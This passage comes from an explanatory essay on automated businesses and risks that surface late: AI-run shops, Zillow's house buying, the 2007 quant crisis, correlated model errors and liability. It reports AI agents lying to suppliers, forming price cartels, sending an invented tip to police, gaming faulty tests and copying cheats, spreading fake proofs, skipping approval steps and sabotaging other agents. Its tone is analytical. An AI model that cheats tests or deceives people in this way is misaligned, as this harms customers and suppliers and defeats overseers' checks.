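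Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. In Stockholm, it told an agent running on Google's Gemini to operate a profitable café and be friendly. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed the agent's limited memory, since it forgot what it had already ordered.

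An agent called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the staff policy it had written. When a journalist visited in September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

The published accounts of these shops describe blunders and very little calculated cheating, which gives some support to the objection that conduct in a game does not carry over to real shops. But the behavior of an agent that gives away its stock is weak evidence of what a more skilled one would do. The shops also used different models from those that cheated most in the simulation, and had staff nearby and customers who could complain to a person.

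Shevlin thought released models were less likely to behave this way, because companies first give them extra training in good behaviour. That training may help, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell several of the models that lied to simulated suppliers. An agent's false statements can also reach real people, as when the Philadelphia police received the invented murder tip. This evidence justifies checking a shop agent's emails and refunds, though it can't show how often such an agent would cheat.

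### How a test's length and scope decide which costs are late

Whether a cost counts as late depends on when the results are measured. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents run vending operations at several sites, notes that most evaluations of shopping and sales agents end with a completed task, conversation or transaction, although a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. The Stockholm agent's glove order might have been recorded as a success in a test that ended with the purchase, but a year-long test would count the wasted money.

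Suppose a customer brings a shop $1 of profit a month and will never return if the shop refuses a $3.50 refund. Refusing loses money if the customer would have stayed for more than three and a half months. In a test that runs from January to December, an agent raises its score by refusing refunds from mid-September. In a one-month test, it would gain by refusing every time.

Andon Labs could reduce this effect by hiding the end date, so that agents always had a reason to keep customers and suppliers. But this might also make cartels more stable. When everyone knows which day is the last, each member gains by undercutting the others on that day. If they all expect this, they have no reason to keep the agreement the day before either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the cartel can collapse well before the end. Hiding the end date would remove the starting point for this reasoning.

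A longer test would still miss costs that don't reduce the agent's bank balance, such as the $52 a day that customers lose to the cartel in the earlier example. To count those costs, the test would have to score customers' losses as well, or subtract them from the agent's profit.

Andon Labs found the lies and cartels by reading the agents' reasoning, notes and emails, none of which affect the score. It could therefore detect them before any of these costs appeared. A company could check its own shop agent the same way if it keeps those records and the agent does not learn to hide what it is doing.

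## Zillow's automated house buying

Zillow Offers, run by the American property website Zillow, was a far larger automated business than any of these shops. Between 2018 and 2021 it used a pricing model to buy thousands of houses for cash, then repaired them and tried to resell them within months. The model estimated prices, but human managers decided how fast to buy and how generous to be, so the program was not a modern AI agent. Its results per house looked excellent shortly before it lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

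### From two cities to 9,680 houses in a quarter

Zillow Offers started in Phoenix and Las Vegas and later operated in 25 cities, according to the AI Incident Database. When a homeowner asked for an offer, Zillow based it on a forecast of what the house would sell for three to six months later. BloombergQuint reports that a team of property experts in Seattle vetted the offers in the early years.

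On the day it announced the closure, Zillow (2021) told investors that it had set out to be a market maker, a dealer that earns a small margin on each trade without betting on the direction of prices. It aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the houses it sold.

In the third quarter of 2019, Zillow sold 1,211 houses, and the division that ran the house-buying program beat the company's forecasts for its revenue and earnings. But the division lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company had told shareholders that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, so it had a strong reason to grow.

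In the second quarter of 2021, when house prices were rising very fast, Zillow's average return on a house was 5.76%, nearly three times the top of its target range. This meant that its forecasts were well off, but the result looked like success because the errors happened to make money.

Zillow bought 3,805 houses that quarter and sold 2,086. In the next quarter it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032. In October it stopped making new offers and blamed a labor shortage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was soon trying to sell about 7,000 houses to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

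On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing the program. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy. It also expected to spend $175 million to $230 million on the closure and planned to cut about a quarter of its roughly 8,000 jobs.

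The AI Incident Database gives an average gross loss of $80,771 per house sold in the third quarter. That figure is misleading because it spreads the write-down on unsold houses over the 3,032 houses Zillow sold. The write-down was about $100,000 per house sold, so without it those sales made an average gross profit of about $19,500. Anyone who looked only at completed sales would still have seen a profit in September.

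### Why the offers that sellers accept are too high

Sellers could reject Zillow's offers, and they often knew things about their houses that the model didn't account for, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbor. This creates adverse selection, in which the better-informed side accepts mainly the deals that favor it.

Suppose a house is worth $300,000. The model's estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average, with a standard error of $15,000. The company offers exactly what the model estimates, and sellers, who know the true value, accept only offers above it. They therefore turn down all the underestimates and accept all the overestimates. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard error σ, the average overpayment is

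(2 / (σ√(2π))) ∫₀^∞ x e^(−x²/(2σ²)) dx = σ × √(2/π)

The factor of 2 appears because only half of the errors are positive. With σ = $15,000, the company overpays by about $12,000 per house. A larger sample would not reduce this, and comparing the model's estimates with past sale prices would not reveal it, because the estimates are right on average. They are too high only for the houses the company gets to buy. This is regressional Goodhart, because sellers determine which houses those are by choosing which offers to accept.

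The winner's curse is a similar problem in auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, the winner is often the one who overestimated it most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Zillow faced this problem because a homeowner could also get an offer from Opendoor, its larger rival, and take the higher one.

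AI systems and their developers can make the same mistake. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), language models bid in simulated auctions, and the winners' average loss grew from 2.54 with four bidders to 5.55 with seven. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that measure well. Suppose a change makes a system worse by an amount e, and the measurement has a standard error of e. If the system keeps the change only when the measured effect is positive, a kept change will appear to improve the system by about 0.53e on average, which overstates its true effect by about 1.53e.

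A company can still make money buying houses, because many people will accept less for a fast and certain sale. If sellers in the example would accept up to $20,000 less than their house is worth, the company can subtract $20,000 from every estimate. Half of them still accept, and the company pays an average of $8,000 less than each house is worth. That margin has to cover repairs and selling costs.

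### Three explanations for the loss

In two quarters, Zillow's average return fell from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5% to 7%.

Adverse selection probably contributed, but it was also present in the profitable second quarter, so it can't explain the swing unless it got much worse. It may have, because the overpayment is proportional to the model's standard error. If fast-moving prices had doubled that error to $30,000, the average overpayment in the example would have risen from 4% of the house's value to 8%. An Opendoor co-founder blamed adverse selection, according to Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint*, but Opendoor was a competitor with an interest in blaming Zillow's pricing and not the whole industry. Zillow could test the explanation better by comparing the later sale prices of houses whose owners accepted its offers with those of houses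 whose owners refused.

The evidence that managers chose to buy more is stronger. BloombergQuint reports that Zillow cut back human checks to get offers out faster. By spring 2021, its models had underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low to win as many houses as executives wanted. On the November call, the finance director said Zillow had decided to buy faster after a strong first quarter.

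Investors who sued Zillow allege that purchasing managers raised the model's offers by as much as 7% as part of "Project Ketchup", an effort to catch up with competitors. The U.S. District Court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), an order that let the investors sue as a group, describes these allegations. They remain unproven, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2026) lists a trial date in September 2027. Even if managers had added the full 7% to every offer, that would account for only a little over half of the swing.

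Inman (2021), a property news site, repeats an employee's account that Zillow was buying 74% of the houses offered to it in southern California, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said that across the whole program only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. The two figures may cover different periods or count requests differently. If the employee's figure is right, it was a useful warning. In the example, a company that stops subtracting $20,000 sees acceptances jump from 50% to 91%, and goes from paying $8,000 too little to paying $2,700 too much. The company would notice the jump within weeks, long before it resold the houses.

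The housing market only slowed, although the third explanation is that it turned. Two weeks after the closure, Lambert (2021), in *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook*, reported that the company expected American house prices to rise another 13.6% in a year. But a slowdown is enough to cause losses if offers assume rapid growth. If a company expects prices to rise 6% before it resells a house and they rise 2%, it loses 4 percentage points even though prices rose.

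Some individual purchases look bad even allowing for this. Fortune (2022) describes a house near Cincinnati that its owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000, asked for $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000. *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 of Zillow's houses. The study found that Zillow had vastly overpaid in some cities, which left it exposed to even a mild slowdown.

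Opendoor kept buying houses in the same national market. In the third quarter of 2021, its purchases rose by 79% from the previous quarter and its resales by 72%, according to its *OPEN Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021). Zillow's purchases rose by 154% and its sales by only 45%. These figures suggest that the slowdown alone did not force Zillow out, though they don't show whether Opendoor paid sensible prices.

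The explanations also reinforce one another. Most likely, managers raised offers to catch up with a rising market, which used up the margin that protected Zillow from adverse selection, and price growth then slowed before Zillow could resell the houses.

### How a rising market can make the worse policy look better

Suppose the company in the example tries two policies on 100 sellers each. The cautious policy subtracts $20,000 from every estimate, and the generous one subtracts nothing. The table compares flat prices with a 6% rise in the four months before resale, about the pace of the 19.9% annual growth that Fortune (2021) reported. It leaves out repairs and other costs.

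| | Cautious offers | Generous offers |
|---|---|---|
| Houses bought | 50 | 91 |
| Profit per house, flat prices | $8,000 | −$2,700 |
| Total profit, flat prices | $400,000 | −$250,000 |
| Profit per house, prices up 6% | $26,000 | $15,300 |
| Total profit, prices up 6% | $1.30 million | $1.39 million |

In the rising market, the generous policy earns more in total, although it overpays for the average house. A manager who judged the trial by total profit would expand that policy. The cautious policy still earns more per house, but a company that ran only the generous one would see a healthy 5% gain per house and have nothing to compare it with.

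A bigger pilot would not help much, because all the houses depend on the same market. Suppose the forecast for each house has an error of its own, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the forecast for the whole market has a standard deviation of 4. The average error across n houses then has a standard deviation of

√(4² + 5²/n)

That is 4.03 points for 100 houses and 4.00 for 10,000. The errors for individual houses cancel out, but the market error doesn't. A company that aimed to break even would land within Zillow's 2-point target 38% of the time, however many houses it bought.

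Zillow could have learned more from a small pilot by comparing the gain on each resale with local price changes over the same months. A house bought for $300,000 and sold for $315,000 made a 5% gain, but if similar houses nearby rose by 6%, Zillow did worse than someone who paid the market price and waited. This comparison removes most of the luck, but it can't show how the policy would do in a slowdown if the pilot never went through one.

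### What changed as the program grew

The forecast errors, the better-informed sellers and the reliance on price growth were there from the start. As Zillow grew, it could not find enough workers to repair houses as quickly as it bought them, so it held them longer and had to forecast prices further ahead. It also had much more money at risk. The write-down came to about $31,000 for each house bought in the third quarter, and a pilot of 100 houses with the same average loss would have cost only about $3 million. All of this could have happened even if Zillow's buying was never widespread enough to move prices.

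Barton said the program might have to be 10 or 20 times as large to succeed, and that his models showed a high chance that a program of that size would put the whole company at risk at some point. His concern seems justified, because a proportional write-down at ten times the size would have been about $3 billion, and Zillow had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. He also said the results made Zillow look more like a housing trader using borrowed money than the market maker it had meant to be.

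The comparison with crash insurance only partly fits. Zillow's record of good returns was a poor guide to the risk and ended in a large loss. But Zillow discovered the problem within months, because it had to resell the houses, and it stopped while it could still afford to. Its shareholders and staff bore most of the loss, and the sellers it overpaid gained.

### Automated house buying in 2026

The business continues on a smaller scale. Offerpad, another house buyer, had revenue of $78.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, below its forecast of at least $90 million. Johansen (2026) reported in *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that the company cut its purchases when mortgage rates rose.

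Opendoor bought 1,169 houses in the third quarter of 2025 and then began expanding quickly. A year later it bought 4,865 in a quarter but sold only 2,728, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026). That was 1.8 houses bought for every one sold, compared with 3.2 for Zillow in its last full quarter of buying. Opendoor was left with $2.57 billion of houses, wrote down their value by $53 million and reported a net loss of $218 million. Management conceded that the company was behind on its goal of turning a profit, by its own adjusted measure, by the end of the year.

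Opendoor (2026) invites investors to judge it partly by the share of its houses that have been on the market for more than 120 days. That share fell from 33% to 10% in the first quarter of 2026, while purchases rose by 45%. Faster resales may explain part of the drop, but a company can also lower the share just by buying more houses, since a newly listed house takes four months to reach 120 days. By the third quarter the share had risen again, from 9% to 18%.

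## Strategies that fail when many use them

Some strategies become dangerous because many people use them, unlike Zillow's, which could have lost money even if no other company had been buying houses by computer. In the second week of August 2007, several prominent hedge funds that picked shares with mathematical models lost heavily within three days, although the stock market rose on the first two. The press reported that they had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", but if returns followed a bell curve, nobody should expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe.

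Most of these funds were market-neutral. They bought shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal value of shares they expected to do badly. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, ideally for less.) The effects of a rise or fall in the whole market then roughly cancel out, so investors expected these funds to be safe from most market swings.

### How one sale spread

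Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better, betting that the gap will narrow. They calculated its returns with little borrowing and at 8:1 leverage, which makes gains and losses four times as large:

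| August 2007 | Return with little borrowing | Return at 8:1 leverage | What $100 on Monday night becomes at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | $85 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | $75 |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | $93 |

A fund that held on until Friday recovered most of its money. One that sold out on Thursday made its 25% loss permanent.

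Khandani and Lo think it happened like this:

1. A large fund or a bank's trading desk had to raise cash or cut its risk quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments.
2. It sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had shorted. The first group fell in price and the second rose.
3. Other funds held similar positions, so they lost money on both groups.
4. Those funds then cut their own positions, by choice or because their lenders insisted. They were making the same trades as the first seller, which pushed prices further.
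5. By Thursday night the selling had largely run its course, and on Friday prices moved back.

When a fund has borrowed to invest, a modest loss can force a large sale. Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares, bought with $25 of its own money and $75 of loans, and its lender allows at most $4 of shares for each $1 of the fund's own money. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund has $95 of shares and only $20 of its own money. It may now hold only $80 of shares, so it has to sell $15 worth, or about 16% of its remaining shares. XIV collapsed through a similar spiral of forced trades, but a few products held most of the positions in that case, whereas many separate firms held them in 2007.

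The firms probably had similar positions because they had searched the same historical data with similar methods, and many measured risk with the same commercial software. The strategy's success had also attracted competitors. Its average daily return in the simulation fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To match the 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 instead of 2:1. Clients who looked only at returns might have seen little change while the danger of a forced sale grew.

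A test against the previous crisis would have been reassuring, because the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default ruined other kinds of hedge funds. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more money was invested in the strategy, funds were borrowing more to run it, and more firms ran it alongside mortgage investments.

Friday's rebound is good evidence for a forced sale, because prices would probably not have recovered so fast if the strategy had stopped working. But Khandani and Lo call their account tentative, since all their evidence was indirect. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, they simulated portfolios based on five factors used to value shares, and found signs that funds had begun selling in July and continued until the end of the year.

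### How a shared shock hides in the data

Investors often spread their money over several funds whose returns have a low correlation, meaning that they seldom rise and fall together. In the 2001 article that introduced Capital Decimation Partners, Lo showed that this can fail because the returns can suddenly start moving together. He called the problem phase-locking, a physics term for independent movements that suddenly become synchronized.

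In a simplified form of his model, the return of fund i in any period is

Rᵢ = aᵢ + I × Z + eᵢ

Here aᵢ is the fund's usual return and eᵢ is noise that affects only that fund, with variance (the square of the standard deviation) σ². Z is a shock that affects every fund equally, with an average of zero and variance σ_Z². The switch I is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, so most periods have no shock.

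Two funds move together only because of the shock, so their covariance is the variance of I × Z, which is pσ_Z². Each fund's total variance is pσ_Z² + σ². Correlation is covariance divided by total variance:

correlation over all periods = pσ_Z² / (pσ_Z² + σ²)

Lo set p at 0.001 and made the shock's variance ten times that of the noise. With σ² = 1, the correlation is 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%. During a shock the switch is on, so p drops out of the formula:

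correlation during a shock = σ_Z² / (σ_Z² + σ²) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

The overall correlation is tiny because the shock is so rare that it accounts for only about 1% of the total variance. Even a shock with 100 times the variance of the noise would raise the correlation to only about 9%.

An investor is unlikely to measure even that 1% correlation. If each period is a month, an eight-year record has a 91% chance of containing no shock. Distinguishing a 1% correlation from zero takes roughly 40,000 observations, or more than 3,000 years of monthly returns.

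Spreading money across more funds doesn't help either. In an ordinary month, the average return of 100 such funds has a standard deviation a tenth of one fund's. During a shock, the noise still averages out but the shock does not, so the standard deviation of the average return is about 32 times as large as in an ordinary month.

In the model, the shock comes from outside the funds, and its size does not depend on how many funds there are. In August 2007, however, the funds' own trades caused much of the damage, so the danger grew with the amount of money in the strategy.

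### Crowding, correlated failure and imitation

AI agents could fail together in both of these ways, and also by copying one another. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents to buy supplies:

- Crowding: the agents all order from the cheapest supplier, which runs out. The strategy works for ten companies and fails for 1,000.
- Correlated failure: a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and every agent misreads the total and pays ten times too much. Each would have made this mistake even if it had been the only agent in the world.
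- Imitation: one agent discovers that marking an order "urgent" skips the approval step, and records this in a file that other agents read. They start doing it too.

(The vending-machine cartel was different because its members gained by acting together.) A developer who thought to test a single agent on the new layout could find the invoice fault. The other two problems appear only when agents share a supplier or a file.

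Correlation between failures does not necessarily raise the average loss. If each of 1,000 companies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each day, an average of one fails per day, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, few companies need help at any one time. If they all have the same cause, no company fails for almost three years on average, and then all 1,000 need help on the same day. People can easily mistake the years without failures for safety, as can sellers of insurance against market crashes.

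### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies make many of the same errors, so using a mix of them reduces this risk less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

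Forecasting models also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though that figure comes from earlier research on other questions.

A panel of models is therefore worth less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

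k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and the measured φ of 0.391, that is 2.2. More judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the test deliberately included sentences that people disagree about. In the Colombian study, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

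Knowing exactly how often each pair of models fails together isn't enough to work out how often all of them will. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as if their errors were independent. All three might fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures its effect with 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model based on pairs predicted. Because this rate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

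The format of a test can also hide shared failures. If a multiple-choice question has four options and dozens of models answer it, at least one is likely to be right by luck. On a set of graduate-level science questions, every multiple-choice question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen had models write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on the same 12.7%.

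A company might have one model check another's work and choose the two from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each make mistakes 20% of the time (p), lowering the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured a similar change in correlation when they paired open models from different families, using judgements read from the models' internal activity. Joint mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

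A more accurate checker may help more than an unrelated one. If p falls to 5% while ρ rises to 0.6, joint mistakes fall to 3.1%. But the checker misses 62% of the first model's mistakes, up from 49%, so those that remain are harder to catch.

### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

A shared tool can do harm even without a shock. Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells the same ranking to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

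In an invented example, one of three applicants is much better than the other two. A human evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | One of them does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Only firm A | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
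| Both | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm A gains by adopting the algorithm, and firm B then gains by following, but both end up worse off than when they started. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best applicant last, both firms miss her, whereas a second human evaluator might have noticed her. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which an algorithm better than the human evaluators has this effect.

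A pilot at firm A would correctly measure an improvement from 44% to 50.5%, but it could not show what would happen once firm B bought the same product.

The size of the loss is open to dispute. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms settle on. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They find this reassuring, and the loss in the example is far smaller than the limit. But the limit still allows half of the value to be lost, and it holds only if each ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. An algorithm with a systematic bias may not meet that condition.

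Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work if the number of jobs stays the same. That is a good answer for hiring, but it doesn't carry over to agents that fail together, because the number of mistaken payments or deleted files isn't fixed. They accept that a variety of algorithms gathers more information, and suggest that one system combining many algorithms could keep this benefit. The evidence on shared errors suggests that such a system would gain less than one would expect from the number of models in it.

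### What has happened among working agents

Copies of one model behave even more alike than different models do. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and many wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. Asking repeatedly is a sensible tactic for one agent, but it causes crowding when many agents do it. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

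These were experiments, and Anthropic describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and will not all be Claude. Only one of its experiments was based on behaviour it had seen in real use. In that experiment, agents with conflicting instructions sabotaged one another's work.

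Anthropic's four cybersecurity break-ins are a small real example of correlated failure, because all four followed from one outside partner's configuration error. But there is little public evidence of a large failure among working agents like the one in August 2007. The experiments make such a failure plausible but don't show how likely it is.

### Agents that copy a cheat

The strongest evidence on imitation comes from Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a set of 17 experiments at Harvard Business School. They involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. (An agent that took part in several rounds counts once for each round.)

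Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass it.

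When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In live teams, some of that difference might come from the problems, since one that tempts the first agent may also tempt the next. Vaid avoided this in another experiment by planting cheats in the record:

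| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is large for all three, but Luna's starting rate is 44% instead of 7%. The main reason seems to be one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave lone agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

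Detecting and rejecting cheats did not stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Later agents saw these cheats in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 34% of those agents cheated. That rate alone doesn't show how much the rejected cheats contributed, because agents in other experiments cheated at similar rates with an empty record. In more informative comparisons that changed only the label, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents therefore seem to use the record both as a sign of what is allowed and as a source of working code.

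Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The spread evidently depends heavily on the task, and two problems are too few to show which result is more typical.

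### Why a test of one agent understates the rate in a group

A developer who tested these agents one at a time might report a cheating rate of 7%. But in a group, it takes only one cheat to change what all the others see. Suppose n agents share a record, each has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and the system accepts every cheat. The chance of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.93ⁿ. If agents then cheat 94% of the time when the record contains a cheat and 4% when it doesn't, the expected rates are:

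| Agents sharing a record | Chance of a cheat in the first round | Expected cheating rate in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 27% |
| 16 | 69% | 66% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 94% |

The 7% correctly measures how often an agent cheats when it can't see other agents' work. Testing more agents alone would only make that estimate more precise. Even if just one agent in 1,000 cheated when alone, a group of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one cheater for the others to copy.

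The calculation assumes that agents decide independently in the first round and that everyone reads the same record. If cheats cluster on a few tempting problems, fewer groups will have a cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which would also break the chain.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. In another experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat. That number fell to 12 when there was also a warning, and to 2 when there were two warnings.

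### What the artificial tasks leave open

Agents had no honest way to pass Vaid's main task, whereas agents at work usually do have one, which may make them less tempted to cheat. Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

In a Google DeepMind study that came closer to ordinary work, researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematics problems and a shared bulletin board, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it. According to tbreak, a technology site, one agent found a hole in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the unsolved problems. Nobody had planted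 the first cheat. Other agents examined the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without human prompting, but Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop the spread.

Shared files also let agents pass on good methods, and cutting the agents off from one another would prevent that. A less disruptive remedy might be to delete rejected cheats from the record instead of only labelling them, but Vaid leaves that for future experiments.

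## Liability and insurance: charging for late losses in advance

A company has little reason to look for hidden faults in its agents if other people will bear the losses. Liability law can change that by making the company pay for the harm its agents cause. Insurance can turn a possible payment years from now into a yearly premium.

The payments company's shortcut saves $10 a task and causes errors that cost an average of $20 a task. The company gains $10 a task if customers bear those losses, but loses an average of $10 a task if it has to pay for them. Even if it is liable, its books show a profit until the first error. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $20 a task from the first day, so the shortcut would never look profitable.

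Liability discourages the shortcut only as far as the company expects to pay. Let s be the saving per task, p the chance of an error, H the harm it does, A the most the company can pay, and q the chance that the victims claim and win. The shortcut loses money on average only if

p × q × min(H, A) > s

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the company can pay in full, the left side is $20 × q. The shortcut is therefore still profitable if victims win compensation less than half the time.

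### When the loss is larger than the company

The owners of a limited company can usually lose no more than they invested. If a claim exceeds the company's assets, the company goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a company has $100 million and every victim claims and wins. The average harm is $20 a task in each row below:

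| Harm per error | Frequency | Company's average payment per task | Result of saving $10 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 in 100,000 | $20 | Loses $10 |
| $200 million | 1 in 10 million | $10 | Breaks even |
| $2 billion | 1 in 100 million | $1 | Gains $9 |

Liability therefore deters least when the loss is rare and very large, which is also when testing is least likely to find it.

A law could require the company to buy insurance for the full $2 billion. Without such a law, the company has little reason to pay $20 a task for cover when its own average loss is only $1.

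Insurance can also make companies less careful, a problem called moral hazard. If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the agent skips the check, a company whose agent skips it keeps the $10, and the insurer pays for the errors.

### The EU's new product liability rules

In the European Union, people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* explicitly counts software as a product. Its articles don't mention AI, but its preamble includes AI developers among the software developers the directive covers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes.

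The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The old directive covers only products launched before December 9, so neither directive covered products launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in May 2026, closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

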